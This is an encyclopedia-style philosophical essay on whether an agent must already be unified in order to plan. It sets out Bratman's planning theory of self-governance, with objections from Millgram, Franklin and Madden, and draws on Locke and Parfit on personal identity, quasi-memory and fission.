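# Unity of agency: must a system already be unified to form and carry out plans?

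## What is a plan, and what would it mean for an agent to be unified?

Unity of agency is a topic in the philosophy of action, which studies what it is to do something for a reason. The topic concerns what makes a person's many wants, decisions and actions, some of them years apart, those of one agent. Recent debate centres on planning. To plan is to settle now what to do later, which seems to require someone who is present at both times and stands by the decision at both. Philosophers disagree about whether unity or planning comes first. On one view, only an agent who is already unified can plan. On another, which Michael Bratman of Stanford University has developed since the 1980s, planning is much of what makes a person one agent over time. It may also be possible to carry out plans with less unity than either view supposes.

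For example, a researcher decides on Monday to submit a grant application on Friday. She leaves most of the details open, such as which part she will write first and who will check the budget. When a friend proposes a Thursday trip, she turns it down because she expects to need the day. She also has a policy of not working on Sundays, which she adopted years ago and rarely thinks about.

### Intentions, plans and policies

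Philosophers long tried to explain intention in terms of desire and belief. On this approach, if someone types with the intention of winning a grant, her intention is nothing more than wanting the grant and believing that typing will help. The approach has trouble explaining the researcher's intention on Monday, when she already intends to submit but has done nothing about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), Donald Davidson, who defended the approach in the 1960s, came to see this difficulty and later identified such an intention with an unconditional judgement that the action is desirable. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman (1987) instead took intentions for the future as the basic case and asked what they do in a person's thinking.

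On his account, an intention is a commitment to do something, and it settles the matter unless there is cause to reopen it. A desire, however strong, does not settle what to do. The researcher may long for the mountains more than for anything else that week and still treat Thursday as an open question. She can also want to spend Thursday walking and want to spend it writing without being at fault, but she would be irrational to intend both while believing that she could not do both.

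An intention cannot be a judgement about what is best either. Suppose two funding bodies would suit her project equally well. If intending something means judging it better than every alternative, she cannot intend to apply to either. If it means judging it no worse than the alternatives, she could intend to apply to each, even knowing that the rules allow only one application. Bratman raised this dilemma against Davidson. People in such a position simply pick one option and then act on it.

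Sinhababu, in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, denies that this takes a separate state of mind. He defends the older view that an intention is a desire paired with a belief, and tries to use it to explain the same facts that impressed Bratman: intentions control conduct, they have inertia, and further reasoning starts from them. The question of unity arises on either view, since a commitment made on Monday would still have to last until Friday even if it consisted of desires and beliefs.

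A plan is a structure of intentions, usually partial at first. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) distinguish two ways in which it can be partial. It may cover some stretches of time but not others, as when the researcher has no plans for Wednesday evening. It may also fix an end and leave the means for later, as when she decides to submit a budget without deciding how to draw one up. Bratman and his co-authors think this second kind of gap matters more, because it gives the planner something definite to reason about. On Monday afternoon, she can work out how to get a budget by Friday without having to consider everything she could do next.

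Her plan also narrows the options she considers. Given what she already intends, and how long she expects the writing to take, she rules out the Thursday trip without weighing it against the application. Bratman calls this a filter of admissibility, and in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) he illustrates it with a plan to fly home on Sunday evening. He has to get from the hotel to the airport. The afternoon limousine would get him there, but he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, which rules it out. He is left with a cab and a bus, and only then do his ordinary desires and beliefs come in, as he weighs speed and convenience against cost.

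A policy is an open-ended plan to act in a certain way whenever circumstances of a certain kind arise. Like other plans, it filters options. If the funding body moved the deadline to the following Monday, the researcher would gain Saturday as a working day, but her policy would still rule out Sunday. Some policies concern the agent's own motives. Bratman came to give a large role in his theory to these "self-governing policies", which are about which desires to treat as reasons and how much weight to give them.

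Bratman argues that plans can play this role only if planners meet certain demands, the plan norms. One is consistency, which requires that it be possible to carry out all of one's plans together if one's beliefs are true. Another is means-end coherence. If the researcher believes that her head of department must sign the form by Thursday noon, she has to form an intention to get the signature while there is still time. She can leave the matter open on Monday, because the norm requires only as much detail as she believes the plan needs at that point. She could also satisfy the norm by giving up the application. On the reading Bratman came to adopt, the irrationality lies in the combination of intending the end, believing the means necessary and not intending the means.

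The remaining norm is stability. The researcher should not keep reconsidering whether to apply, though some discoveries require her to. If she learns that the funding body has closed, she cannot rationally go on intending to submit. If she finds another reason to apply, she has no cause to reconsider. The cases in between are harder, such as when she hears that another funding body offers a similar grant with an easier form.

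### Why settle anything early?

A being that could think instantly and without effort would have little use for plans. Bratman and colleagues describe an idealised agent of this kind, which works out at every instant which available action has the highest expected utility, meaning the value of its possible outcomes weighted by how likely each is. It could wait until Friday to decide what to do on Friday. People cannot, because thinking takes time, and the longer they think, the more likely it is that the world changes and makes their starting assumptions false. If the researcher decides on Monday, when she has an hour to spare, she can use that hour's thinking on Friday, when she may have no time to think. Deciding early also helps when she can expect to judge badly at the time, for example at five in the afternoon when the upload page is failing.

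Coordination gives Bratman a further reason. A colleague can promise to read the draft on Wednesday because it will be ready then, and the researcher can book a dentist appointment for the following week because she expects to have finished the application. Changing her mind is also harder once she has built other arrangements around Friday, since she would have to reconsider those too. So it can be reasonable for her to carry out an intention that she would reasonably have dropped had she stopped to think again, because the gain from switching to the easier form may not be worth the time and effort of working out whether to switch.

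The argument supports being the kind of person who does not constantly reconsider, but it less clearly supports sticking to the plan when reconsidering would take little effort and would plainly turn up something better. Millgram, reviewing *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Bratman's 2018 collection of essays, compares this to an old problem about lying. Even if a policy of never lying has good results overall, someone who keeps to it when a particular lie would do more good seems to be worshipping rules. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman accepts that practical benefits of this sort cannot explain by themselves why the plan norms have force in the particular case. He looks for the rest of the explanation in the idea of an agent who governs her own life, at a time and over time. That idea already involves some kind of unity, and there are several candidates.

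### Kinds of unity

Continuity is the persistence of an agent through time, bodily or psychological, however much its aims change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* warns against confusing this with remaining "the same person" in the everyday sense. If a woman's character changes beyond recognition, her friends may say she has become a different person, but they can say this only because she still exists and has changed.

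An agent can persist in this way but lack unity at a time, meaning that its conflicting motives or parts are not resolved into one course of action at a given moment. On Wednesday morning, before she has given her friend a final answer, the researcher has the draft open in one window and train times in another. She types half a sentence, checks the trains, and deletes what she typed. She is the same person all morning, but she hasn't settled on any one thing to do at any point in it.

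Unity over time is the integration of what an agent intends and does at different times. *The Structures of Temporally Extended Agents* (Ferrero 2022) gives a simple example of an agent that lacks it. A pigeon pecks at seeds for ten minutes, doing one thing wholeheartedly at each moment. An observer can correctly describe the ten minutes as a single stretch of foraging that will benefit the bird for hours, but the pigeon is concerned only with the seeds in front of it and has no conception of the stretch. Ferrero's *Introduction to Part 7* of a handbook on agency (2022) draws a similar contrast within human activity. A person can follow a trail of breadcrumbs one crumb at a time, but building a house takes some idea of how the steps fit together.

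Agents who do plan can also be unified at each moment without being unified over time. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, borrows an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a young man must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. He values both and thinks no common measure can rank them. Suppose he decides to stay, then reconsiders and decides to fight. Each choice expresses something he values, and at each moment he knows what he is doing and why. But the second choice does not continue the first, and he could have kept to the first with no less integrity.

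How much unity he loses depends on the level of plan we consider, since he may have kept throughout to a more general plan of giving loyalty its due. Bratman gives the similar example of a law student who switches from criminal law to tort law while still intending to get the degree. Unity over time therefore comes in degrees, and it can survive at one level of planning after it has broken down at another.

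An agent's practical standpoint consists of the attitudes that settle where she stands on what to do, and so represent her. According to Ferrero, it marks off which of her thoughts, feelings and actions are genuinely her own, and it guides her conduct in a way that makes the conduct attributable to her. An agent governs herself when her practical standpoint guides what she thinks and does. Bratman adds that this guidance does not require a little person inside the head. The attitudes themselves guide her, provided that they are coherent enough to amount to a clear position.

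A well-integrated week does not guarantee a single standpoint. The researcher might work smoothly from Monday to Friday, each day's pages following on from the last, without a settled view on whether she wants to remain in research. Millgram mentions a battalion commander acting on orders, whose superiors rightly expect him to plan coherently. Such a commander could integrate months of action in a war on which he has never made up his mind. How far a person's actions can be integrated without a single standpoint is open to dispute, because Bratman counts her plans and policies as part of her standpoint. Someone who located the standpoint in what she loves or values would think this could happen more easily.

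### Locke and Parfit on persisting

The explanation of continuity that matters most for planning goes back to John Locke in the seventeenth century. Locke held that today's person is the same as yesterday's if her consciousness reaches back to yesterday's thoughts and deeds, which most readers take to mean that she remembers them. He denied that her persistence depends on that of a substance, such as a soul. But people forget things they did, so Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, counts other psychological connections besides memory, including the one between an intention and the later act that carries it out. He also lets connections overlap in chains. A person at one time is strongly connected to a person at another if the number of direct connections between them is at least half the number that hold over a day in nearly every actual life. Psychological continuity is an overlapping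 chain of strong connectedness, so it can link the researcher to herself at twenty even if few direct connections remain. Parfit holds that, with provisos about causes and duplicates, her persistence consists in this continuity and there is no deeper fact. He compares a person to a club that stops meeting and whose members, years later, form one with the same name and rules. If no rule settles whether it is the same club, then someone who knows what the members did knows everything, and asking whether it is the same club is an empty question.

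On this view, the connection between the researcher's decision on Monday and her submission on Friday helps make her the same person over time. Christine Korsgaard replies that someone who has to act must regard herself as one agent, whatever the correct metaphysics of personal identity is.

An older objection, which Parfit takes from Bishop Butler, is that Locke's account of personal identity is circular. Butler wrote that consciousness of personal identity presupposes personal identity and therefore cannot constitute it. One can remember only one's own experiences, so memory presupposes the identity Locke wanted it to explain. Parfit answers by defining "quasi-memory", which is like memory except that the experience may have been someone else's. In his example, surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain, and she seems to remember lightning striking a bell tower in Venice,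 a city she has never visited. Once Jane learns where the memory came from, she can accept it as accurate without believing it is about her own past.

Bratman's programme faces a similar objection. If plans presuppose a unified agent, planning can hardly be what unifies her. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what "presuppose" means.

### What "presuppose" could mean

The claim could be about content, meaning that what the researcher has in mind when she plans includes a reference to one agent who decides on Monday and submits on Friday. The wording of an intention does not settle this, because in "I intend to submit", the words "to submit" name an action but not who performs it. Some philosophers, however, think that all intentions are at bottom intentions that something be the case. On that view, the researcher intends that she submit, so her intention does refer to her. Bratman,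 in *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), says that a basic feature of human beings is that they see themselves as agents who persist and who begin, develop and complete projects. Even so, a plan can refer to something that does not exist, as when people planned voyages to islands that were never there. Referring to a unified agent would not by itself make one exist.

Someone might mean instead that a plan works only if a unified agent exists. The researcher cannot press Friday's button on Monday, so something must be in place on Friday to press it, with the right file attached. The claim is that only a unified agent can be relied on to do this. This is partly a question of fact, and we can test it by looking for plans that succeed without a unified agent. Ferrero imagines planners who exist only for a moment. They can work out a sequence of steps and start it, much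 as engineers launch a lander they cannot steer, but they cannot control whether later agents will take the remaining steps.

The third claim is that a plan has authority over an agent, or binds her, only if she is unified in the relevant way. Suppose the researcher wakes on Friday and no longer cares about the grant. Dropping it may be a mistake if Monday's decision was her own, but it is hard to see why it would be if that decision has no more authority over her than a stranger's note.

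Whether a plan succeeds is a separate question from whether it has authority over the agent. Ulysses got past the Sirens as planned because ropes held him to the mast, whether or not his earlier decision had any authority over him while they sang. Bratman calls this successful self-management and denies that it is self-governance. Conversely, the researcher may be fully bound by her plan on Friday but fail to carry it out because she has a fever.

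Whether a system must be unified in order to plan therefore depends on the kind of unity and the kind of dependence in question. Someone could consistently hold that plans succeed only where there is continuity, that they bind only an agent with a single practical standpoint, and that they refer to neither. The word "already" adds a condition about order. An agent might need unity over time to carry out a plan but gain that unity only by planning. Planning would then require unity, but not beforehand. The question is which kinds of unity, if any, an agent must have before it can form a plan, carry it out or be bound by it, and which kinds it can gain by planning.

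## Can an agent's plans and policies make it one agent?

Bratman argues that planning can give a person both unity over time and a practical standpoint, even if she had neither beforehand. He developed this view in *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* and in the essays he collected in *Structures of Agency* (2007). He came to it through an older question about which of a person's conflicting desires at a single moment are really her own.

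Suppose the researcher learns that a colleague, Martin, wrote the hostile assessment that led to the rejection of her previous application. A month later, a funding body asks her to assess one of his applications, and she notices that she wants to mark it down. The desire is hers in the sense that no one else has it. Yet she might sincerely disown it, as people disown an offensive remark that slips out.

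### Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt explained the difference with higher-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. His best-known example is an unwilling addict, who craves a drug but wants the craving not to move him to act. If he takes the drug, he acts on the craving instead of the desire he endorses. On this account, the researcher's desire to be fair to Martin is her own because she wants it to be the one that moves her, while the desire for revenge is not her own because she wants it to have no effect.

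In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson saw no reason why a higher-order desire should have this power. He wrote that adding such desires to a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders" (quoted in the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Structures of Agency*). The researcher might also admire people who get even and wish she were more like them. She would then have higher-order desires on both sides. If a third-order desire is needed to settle the conflict, we can ask what makes that desire hers, and so on without end.

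Saying that at some point the researcher herself steps in and decides does not stop the regress. It makes her something over and above her desires, beliefs and intentions, like a little person in the head who looks them over and chooses. The little person would need motives for choosing, and we would have to ask which of those were really her own. As Millgram (2013) explains in *Segmented Agency*, Bratman therefore accepts a condition that he credits to the philosopher David Velleman. An account of what makes an attitude the agent's own may refer to her attitudes and to how they work together, but not to a further agent behind them.

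Frankfurt later added that the agent must be satisfied with the higher-order desire, meaning that she has no disposition to change it. This requires no further desire, so the regress stops. However, she may lack that disposition simply because she is exhausted or no longer cares, and then her satisfaction is poor evidence of where she stands. In *L'intenzione come autogoverno attraverso il tempo*, Verrucci (2016) also notes that Frankfurt says little about how such attitudes shape a person's conduct over time. Bratman keeps a version of the satisfaction requirement but applies it to policies instead of desires.

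### How plans connect one time with another

Bratman counts three features as core to adult human agency. People reflect on their motives, make plans, and see themselves as agents who persist. Frankfurt's hierarchy concerned reflection. Bratman proposes that plans about one's own motives bring all three features together.

He starts from a broadly Lockean view of persistence, but in his version some psychological ties matter more than others. A belief or a desire can last for decades without referring to any other time. The researcher may like chocolate at forty exactly as she did at twenty, and nothing in the liking is about her earlier or later self. Memory is different, because in order to remember her first job interview she has to represent it as something she went through. As the reviewer of *Structures of Agency* explains, Bratman thinks an intention for the future works like a memory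 pointed the other way. It refers ahead to the later intention with which the same agent will carry it out. (Whether it thereby assumes the identity it is supposed to help explain is a separate dispute.)

On Friday the researcher also refers back to her plan, since she understands what she is doing as submitting the application she had planned to submit. Christopher Franklin (2016), in *Bratman on Identity over Time and Identification at a Time*, stresses that this understanding, not the bare act of pressing the button, refers to the earlier state.

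Policies create many more connections of this kind. The policy of not working on Sundays covers hundreds of Sundays, and on each one the researcher can see her day off as an instance of the policy. A self-governing policy has a broader effect, because it affects which desires lead to plans. Bratman's examples, which Verrucci quotes, include a policy of trying to be less impatient with others and one of never treating a desire for revenge as a legitimate consideration.

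Suppose that when the researcher began assessing other people's work ten years ago, she adopted a policy like the second. She would treat fairness to applicants as a reason and give any desire for revenge no weight. Millgram compares such policies to a spine that runs through a person's life. The researcher submits on Friday because she decided to on Monday, but that decision depended on much older policies about what counts as a reason.

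### What the policy has to be like

Not every intention can settle where an agent stands. The researcher could give in to temptation and form the intention to mark Martin down, yet feel alienated from that intention even while typing the score. For a policy to settle where an agent stands, Bratman therefore requires it to meet several conditions, which Millgram collects from across the essays. The researcher's policy has to meet all of them.

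The policy must determine what role a desire or other consideration has in the agent's deliberation. Her policy gives revenge a weight of zero and fairness a positive weight. A policy can also set a role without assigning a weight. For example, a hiring committee might decide to consider affirmative action only to break ties.

The policy must also be effective, meaning her deliberation follows it because she has the policy. If she scores Martin's application fairly only because she has forgotten who he is, she conforms to the policy by luck.

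Transparency requires that the policy's real function match its content. Millgram imagines a writer whose policy is never to start until he has sharpened his pencils, made coffee, read all the relevant literature and reorganised his files. The policy really serves to put off writing, though he may not realise this. The researcher's policy would also lack transparency if it really served to spare her from ever confronting people who had wronged her.

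The policy must be reflexive, meaning that it supports its own effectiveness. The researcher's policy is to disregard revenge on the basis of that same policy. Millgram compares this to a department deciding by consensus that procedural decisions require consensus. Reflexivity helps to block Frankfurt's regress, because the policy needs no second policy to endorse it. But reflexivity alone cannot give the policy authority, since a policy of always getting even could endorse itself just as well.

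She must not hold the policy merely because holding it is useful, as she would if someone were paying her to. Millgram thinks this condition conflicts with the role Bratman gives policies. People often adopt a plan or policy just to settle a matter, as when the researcher picks one of two equally suitable funding bodies. But Millgram suspects that people who adopt policies about reasons just to settle a matter will only be playacting, like a professor who goes along with a resolution to ignore job candidates' strengths in history without believing that these strengths are irrelevant.

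The comparison seems too harsh. The researcher has no special reason to prefer the funding body she picks, but she isn't pretending to pick it. The professor has to pretend because the resolution contradicts his beliefs. If the researcher's beliefs don't settle how to weigh fairness against, say, helping a promising beginner, she can adopt a policy without pretending.

Finally, she must be satisfied with the policy, which for Bratman means that it does not conflict with her other self-governing policies. A passing wish to be more vindictive makes no difference. But if she also had a policy of retaliating for every slight, she would be satisfied with neither policy, and neither would determine her position on revenge. Millgram would add that one policy can undercut another even when following either would lead to the same action. For example, someone may have a policy of ignoring gossip and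 another policy that she picked up from gossip.

Once the researcher's policy meets these conditions, Bratman can use it to define identification, valuing and self-governance. She identifies with a desire if such a policy gives it a role in her practical reasoning. She values fairness if she wants to be fair and has such a policy of treating that desire as a justifying consideration. She governs herself when such a policy controls the deliberation she acts on. She may feel the desire for revenge more strongly when she gives Martin the score his application deserves, but that desire doesn't represent her.

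The reviewer of *Structures of Agency* doubts that one policy can do all this. The researcher is more likely to think that he has it coming than to reason that she wants revenge and a low score would get it for her. Bratman holds that a policy against treating her desire for revenge as a reason excludes both ways of thinking. The reviewer replies that the thought that he has it coming doesn't mention her desire, so it is hard to see how a policy about the desire excludes it. A policy about revenge itself would exclude it, but that would be more like an ordinary view about what matters than a policy about the researcher's own motives, and the hierarchy that Bratman took over from Frankfurt would play a smaller role.

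### From holding an agent together to speaking for her

Bratman's argument uses a metaphor from this debate. Philosophers say that an attitude "speaks for" an agent, or has the authority to speak for her, when it settles where she stands.

1. What makes someone the same agent over time consists largely in psychological connections of the kind that followers of Locke describe.
2. Part of the function of plans and policies is to create and maintain such connections.
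3. Self-governing policies organise these connections, because they control what counts as a reason when the agent forms and carries out her other plans.
4. An attitude with this organising function has authority to speak for the agent, provided that she is satisfied with it.
5. So a self-governing policy with which she is satisfied speaks for her, and when it guides her thought and action in the right way, she governs herself.

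The first premise is controversial. Some philosophers hold that a person is a living animal and persists as long as the animal lives, whatever happens to her memories and plans. Brent (2018), reviewing *Rational and Social Agency*, a volume of essays on Bratman's work, takes Bratman to assume that a person is a system of mental states. He suggests that she could instead be a physical object that has such states, without being a little person in the head. Franklin reports that Bratman denies trying to reduce persons to states and events, but he agrees that the theory inherits the problems of psychological accounts of identity.

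Much of the argument could hold without that premise. Even if the researcher persists only because a certain organism is alive, her plans may still integrate what she does at different times. But personal identity could not then support the fourth premise, and the authority of her policies would have to come from how they organise her conduct.

The argument depends mostly on that premise in any case, and Millgram complains that Bratman never properly argues for it. He calls the step from "this policy holds me together" to "this policy speaks for me" Bratman's "Master Move", and notes that Bratman tends to introduce it with phrases such as "This suggests the conjecture". Plenty of things hold something together without speaking for it. A cover holds a book together, but the text on the cover may not match what is inside. Police forces hold states together, but a state does not necessarily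 endorse what its police endorse.

Bratman could dismiss the book cover because, unlike a self-governing policy, it involves no attitude towards reasons. The police are harder to dismiss, since they have views and express them. Millgram adds that even if the police and the legislature's official spokesman announce the same thing, only the spokesman speaks for the state. He has that authority because people entitled to appoint him did so. Nobody inside the researcher can appoint one of her attitudes, unless we bring back the little person Bratman set out to avoid.

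This difference between states and persons suggests a defence by elimination. If the researcher has a position on revenge, and no inner official declares it, then some of her attitudes must make it her position. A first-order desire is a poor candidate because she may disown it, and a higher-order desire is only one more desire competing with the rest. A policy that has shaped her reasoning for ten years seems a better candidate than either. The reviewer of *Structures of Agency* also describes Bratman's idea as a comparison, saying that such policies have the best claim to help constitute who she is.

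An argument by elimination works only if no equally good candidate remains. Agnieszka Jaworska, whose 2007 work Franklin discusses, accepts Bratman's strategy of starting from identity over time but concludes that what people care about speaks for them. She wants an account that covers young children and people with Alzheimer's disease, who may lack the abilities that higher-order policies require. Caring about someone can organise a life for decades, at least as thoroughly as a policy can. Bratman agrees that people are identified with what they care about, in Frankfurt's sense of caring. He also allows for "quasi-policies", such as an ideal of citizenship, which give weight to some desires and discount others but are not intentions.

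These concessions make the theory more plausible but weaken the claim that policies have a special status. Someone might have a policy of putting her career before her family and find that she cares more about her family. If both attitudes have organised her life, we cannot tell from that which one represents her own point of view.

Millgram also offers what looks like a direct counterexample. On summer afternoons he daydreams about being rich and works out how he would give the money away. One policy would be to treat an embarrassing name for the gift, such as the Foolish Professorship of Philosophy, as a strong reason to choose a university. He elaborates the fantasy year after year, so it connects him with his past. He has no wish to change it and no competing policy for large sums of money. If he ever became rich, he would probably act on it out of inertia. But he knows that it is a daydream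 and does not speak for him.

Bratman's best answer is that the fantasy doesn't organise what Millgram does. A real policy can do so even when it is for circumstances that may never arise. The researcher has never needed her policy for what to do if the house burns down, but because of it she keeps copies of her files at the office and pays for insurance. Millgram makes no preparations for his gift and turns down nothing that would conflict with it. He imagines a commitment without making one, even if the imagined policy would later affect what he did. The example refutes the claim that any lasting, self-connecting state speaks for the agent, but it is a much weaker objection to the claim that policies do so when they already guide what someone does.

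Millgram also asks why it matters whether an attitude speaks for someone. The usual answer is that people are fully responsible only for what is really their own. He thinks this answer fits badly with a theory like Bratman's. When someone apologises for a rude remark and blames the drink, other people have to be able to check the excuse, and they can hardly check the upper levels of a private hierarchy of attitudes. This objection has force against theories that aim to explain blame and excuse. But Bratman mainly aims to say what it is for a person to govern herself, and she may care about governing herself even when nobody else could tell whether she does.

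### Franklin's objection

Franklin argues that it is a mistake to derive where an agent stands at a moment from what unites her over time. He sets two tests for any theory that explains self-determined action by attitudes with which the agent is identified. The theory must point to such an attitude among the causes of every self-determined action, and it must not count an agent as identified with an attitude from which she is alienated. He thinks Bratman's theory cannot pass both.

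Franklin returns to the unwilling addict to argue that Bratman's account fails the test of alienation. The man's desire for cocaine helps to tie his life together over time, but he is alienated from it, so such ties cannot be enough for identification. A defender could reply that the addict's whole system of attitudes speaks for him, even though this one desire does not. Franklin answers that on Bratman's account only attitudes speak for an agent, and a system of attitudes is not itself an attitude. Bratman could reply more simply that a craving is not a self-governing policy and does not have the function of organising the addict's life. The addict's case shows that psychological ties need a further condition, and Bratman has supplied several.

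Franklin thinks that the satisfaction condition, which is meant to exclude alienated attitudes, makes the theory fail the test of scope. In his example, Kevin is torn between spending the summer on philosophy and devoting it to his family. He comes to judge that giving the summer to his family would be best, all things considered, and decides to do so. The decision seems fully his, yet he is not satisfied with the policy behind it because his commitments still conflict.

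Franklin argues that it doesn't help Bratman to say that Kevin comes to identify with the desire by making the decision, because Bratman needs an attitude that already spoke for Kevin and helped to cause the decision. If Kevin identifies with the desire only by deciding, we again have to ask what made the decision his.

Bratman replied in the same journal. His general position gives him a strong answer about scope, because he claims only to describe one way in which an agent can govern herself. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, describes Bratman's problem as finding what kind of functioning is *sufficient* for full-blown agency. Bratman leaves room for other structures that may also be sufficient. Kevin would then be a counterexample only to the claim that all self-governed action comes from policies with which the agent is satisfied, and Bratman does not make that claim.

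This answer leaves Kevin's case unexplained. If people can govern themselves in such cases by some other means, their policies may be less central to who they are than Bratman suggests. At times he also seems to make a stronger claim. Brent reports that Bratman insisted that when people abandon the way of life for which they made their policies, the change would be good luck unless a stable, plan-like intention guided it. That comes close to saying that no one can govern herself through such a change without a plan.

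A single agent who met all of Bratman's conditions and was still alienated from her policy would refute even the modest claim that those conditions are sufficient. An example would be a woman who grew up with the policy of giving her own ambitions no weight. The policy controls her reasoning and supports itself. She knows its function, accepts it for its own sake, and has no competing policy. But whenever she acts on it, she feels that she is living someone else's life. She is still satisfied with the policy by Bratman's definition, because a feeling of estrangement is not a competing policy.

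She would not count as satisfied in Frankfurt's stricter sense, which requires that she feel no restlessness or resistance. But Franklin points out that people can determine their own actions while feeling both. Bratman could say that a feeling so persistent must reflect some ideal that conflicts with her policy, but he would need a reason to think this is always so.

### Where the first policies come from

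Nobody begins life with a consistent set of policies. Millgram supposes that children copy theirs from parents, television and friends, who have no reason to agree with one another. He argues that if a child sorts out the conflicts herself, she must already own some of the policies, because otherwise she would not be the one doing the sorting. Bratman's theory would then assume what it is supposed to explain. If she cannot, Millgram argues, people will rarely be satisfied with their policies, and hardly anyone will govern herself in Bratman's sense.

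Suppose the researcher's father taught her never to let a slight go, and a teacher taught her to judge the work and not the person. At sixteen she followed whichever rule came to mind first. Over the next few years she lost two friends to feuds, noticed that she was happier when she let things pass, and gradually stopped following her father's rule. By the time she began to assess other people's work, she followed only the teacher's rule, and she made it a policy.

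This kind of sorting requires that she remember what happened, have desires that some outcomes frustrate, and be able to change how she acts. She does not have to own either rule from the outset. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, Bratman says that human beings are purposive agents but also more than that. So he allows for agents that pursue goals without planning or reflecting on their motives. A child could be such an agent before she has any self-governing policies. If so, there is no circle, because an agent that persists and can act on one motive rather than another acquires a practical standpoint it did not have before.

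This reply leaves a lot to luck. With a different father or more forgiving friends, the researcher might have ended up with a policy of revenge that also met all of Bratman's conditions. Those conditions concern how a policy works now, so they do not exclude one acquired through indoctrination. Bratman could add a condition about the policy's history, for example that the agent would not reject it if she learned where it came from. But her response would have to come from attitudes that represent where she stands, and some of those may have the same origin.

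Millgram also questions whether people should want to be satisfied with all their policies. He recalls the Romantics' fear that a personality without inner struggle could not mature. The researcher's conflict at sixteen supports this fear, since without it she might have kept her father's rule for life. Bratman can agree, because his account explains what gives a policy authority, not how people mature. But his account implies that neither rule had that authority during those years, when she was learning most about how to treat people who had wronged her.

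## Does an intention assume that the same person will carry it out?

The researcher had no settled policy on revenge during the years when she was replacing her father's rule with her teacher's, but she continued to exist. Philosophers who follow Locke would explain her persistence partly by the links between what she intended and what she later did, and Bratman draws on their account when he argues that policies unify an agent. But perhaps nobody can form an intention without assuming that she herself will be there to carry it out. If so, the explanation seems circular, because intentions would depend on the identity they were supposed to explain.

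### Butler's objection, extended to intention

Butler brought the same charge against Locke's appeal to memory. He compared memory to knowledge, which presupposes truth and so cannot constitute it. The researcher can know that the post has come only if it has come, so her knowing it cannot be what makes it true. Wiggins (1976) admits in *Locke, Butler and the Stream of Consciousness* that there is room for disagreement about exactly what Butler meant. In *Intentions and Personal Identity* (2005), Rory Madden finds two possible objections in Butler's remark and extends both to intention.

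Madden argues against the neo-Lockean theory, on which a person's persistence consists in psychological continuity. He assumes that a theory of what something consists in must not rely on that thing. He compares the view that being red consists in a tendency to cause a certain kind of experience. If we can describe the experience only as an experience of red, the view uses redness to explain redness. Red things would still cause such experiences, but we would not have learned what redness is.

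The argument from content concerns what a person has in mind when she intends something:

1. To intend to act is to intend that one act oneself.
2. An intention therefore represents the person who has it as the person who will later act.
3. The neo-Lockean theory explains personal identity partly by the links between intentions and the acts that carry them out.
4. An account of what personal identity consists in must not rely on anything that presupposes personal identity.
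5. So the neo-Lockean theory is circular.

The argument from persistence concerns how intentions lead to action:

1. A person's intentions lead to action partly because she is still there when the time comes.
2. Her persistence is therefore one of the causes that connect her intention with her act.
3. If her persistence helps to produce this connection, it cannot consist in it, even partly.
4. The neo-Lockean theory implies that it does, so the theory is circular.

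Madden considers the argument from persistence potentially more serious, because it concerns identity itself and not just a representation of identity.

### Quasi-memory and the theatre-goer

Neo-Lockeans usually answer Butler's objection about memory with quasi-memory, a concept that Sydney Shoemaker proposed and Parfit adopted in *Personal Identity* (1971). Ordinary memories are quasi-memories of one's own experiences, but the concept also allows for quasi-memories of other people's experiences, so a neo-Lockean can appeal to it without presupposing identity.

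Parfit thinks that people who often quasi-remembered other people's lives would stop assuming that their apparent memories were about themselves. Such a memory might take the form "Someone—probably I—did that." If a friend asked one of these people whether she had heard a piece of music before, she might be sure that she quasi-remembered it but not that she was the one who had heard it.

Madden allows that this answer may work for memory and suggests why. Someone who remembers an event from the inside remembers things as to the left, above or ahead, from some point of view. She assumes that the point of view was her own, but this is a further belief. Similarly, she can imagine watching the Earth form without imagining that she, a particular human being, was there. Once Parfit's Jane learned that her memory of Venice came from Paul, she could give up the belief that the point of view was hers,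 but the remembered scene would not change. In the same way, two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after we measure them and find them equal.

Intentions, he argues, have no sensory core of this kind. People can form an intention by writing a few words on a to-do list, without picturing anything. Intentions also depend on what people believe about themselves. A man who intends to go to the theatre tomorrow evening can't go on intending to see the play once he believes that he will be executed at dawn, because he believes he won't exist by then. He could, however, keep a memory of an evening at the theatre even after learning that someone else, not he, had been in the audience.

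The example shows that intentions depend on beliefs about oneself, but not that these beliefs are part of what one intends. Someone who believes a door is welded shut can't intend to walk through it, yet an intention to walk through a door is not about welding. The execution also removes both the theatre-goer and anyone who could inherit his intention, so we can't tell which of the two he needs to count on. To find out, we need a case in which the intention outlasts the person.

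### Fission and quasi-intention

In 1967 Wiggins described such a case, which philosophers call fission. Surgeons divide a person's brain and put each half into a body whose brain they have removed. Two people wake up, each with the original person's character, plans and apparent memories. They are different people, since, as Wiggins puts it, one may shout while the other sulks. So they can't both be the original, and neither has a better claim. Many neo-Lockeans conclude that the original person has ceased to exist, and add to their theory that psychological continuity amounts to identity only if it does not branch. Wiggins doubts that we can really conceive of this happening to persons, but both Parfit and Madden argue from it.

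Suppose the theatre-goer learns that he will undergo this operation at dawn instead of being executed. If he thinks he will not survive it, Madden's principle implies that he can no longer intend to go to the theatre. But he has much less reason than the condemned man to stop planning for the evening. Two people will wake up wanting to see the play and planning to go, so he might reasonably buy a second ticket.

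Parfit would say that the man quasi-intends to go. Quasi-intending is like intending, except that someone else may perform the action. Normally a person can't get someone else to act just by forming an intention, but this man can, because the people who wake up will inherit his intention. In *Personal Identity*, Parfit therefore speaks of quasi-intending "as one of them" to do something. In a passage from *Reasons and Persons* that Madden quotes, Parfit imagines quasi-intending that one of the two roam the world while the other stays at home.

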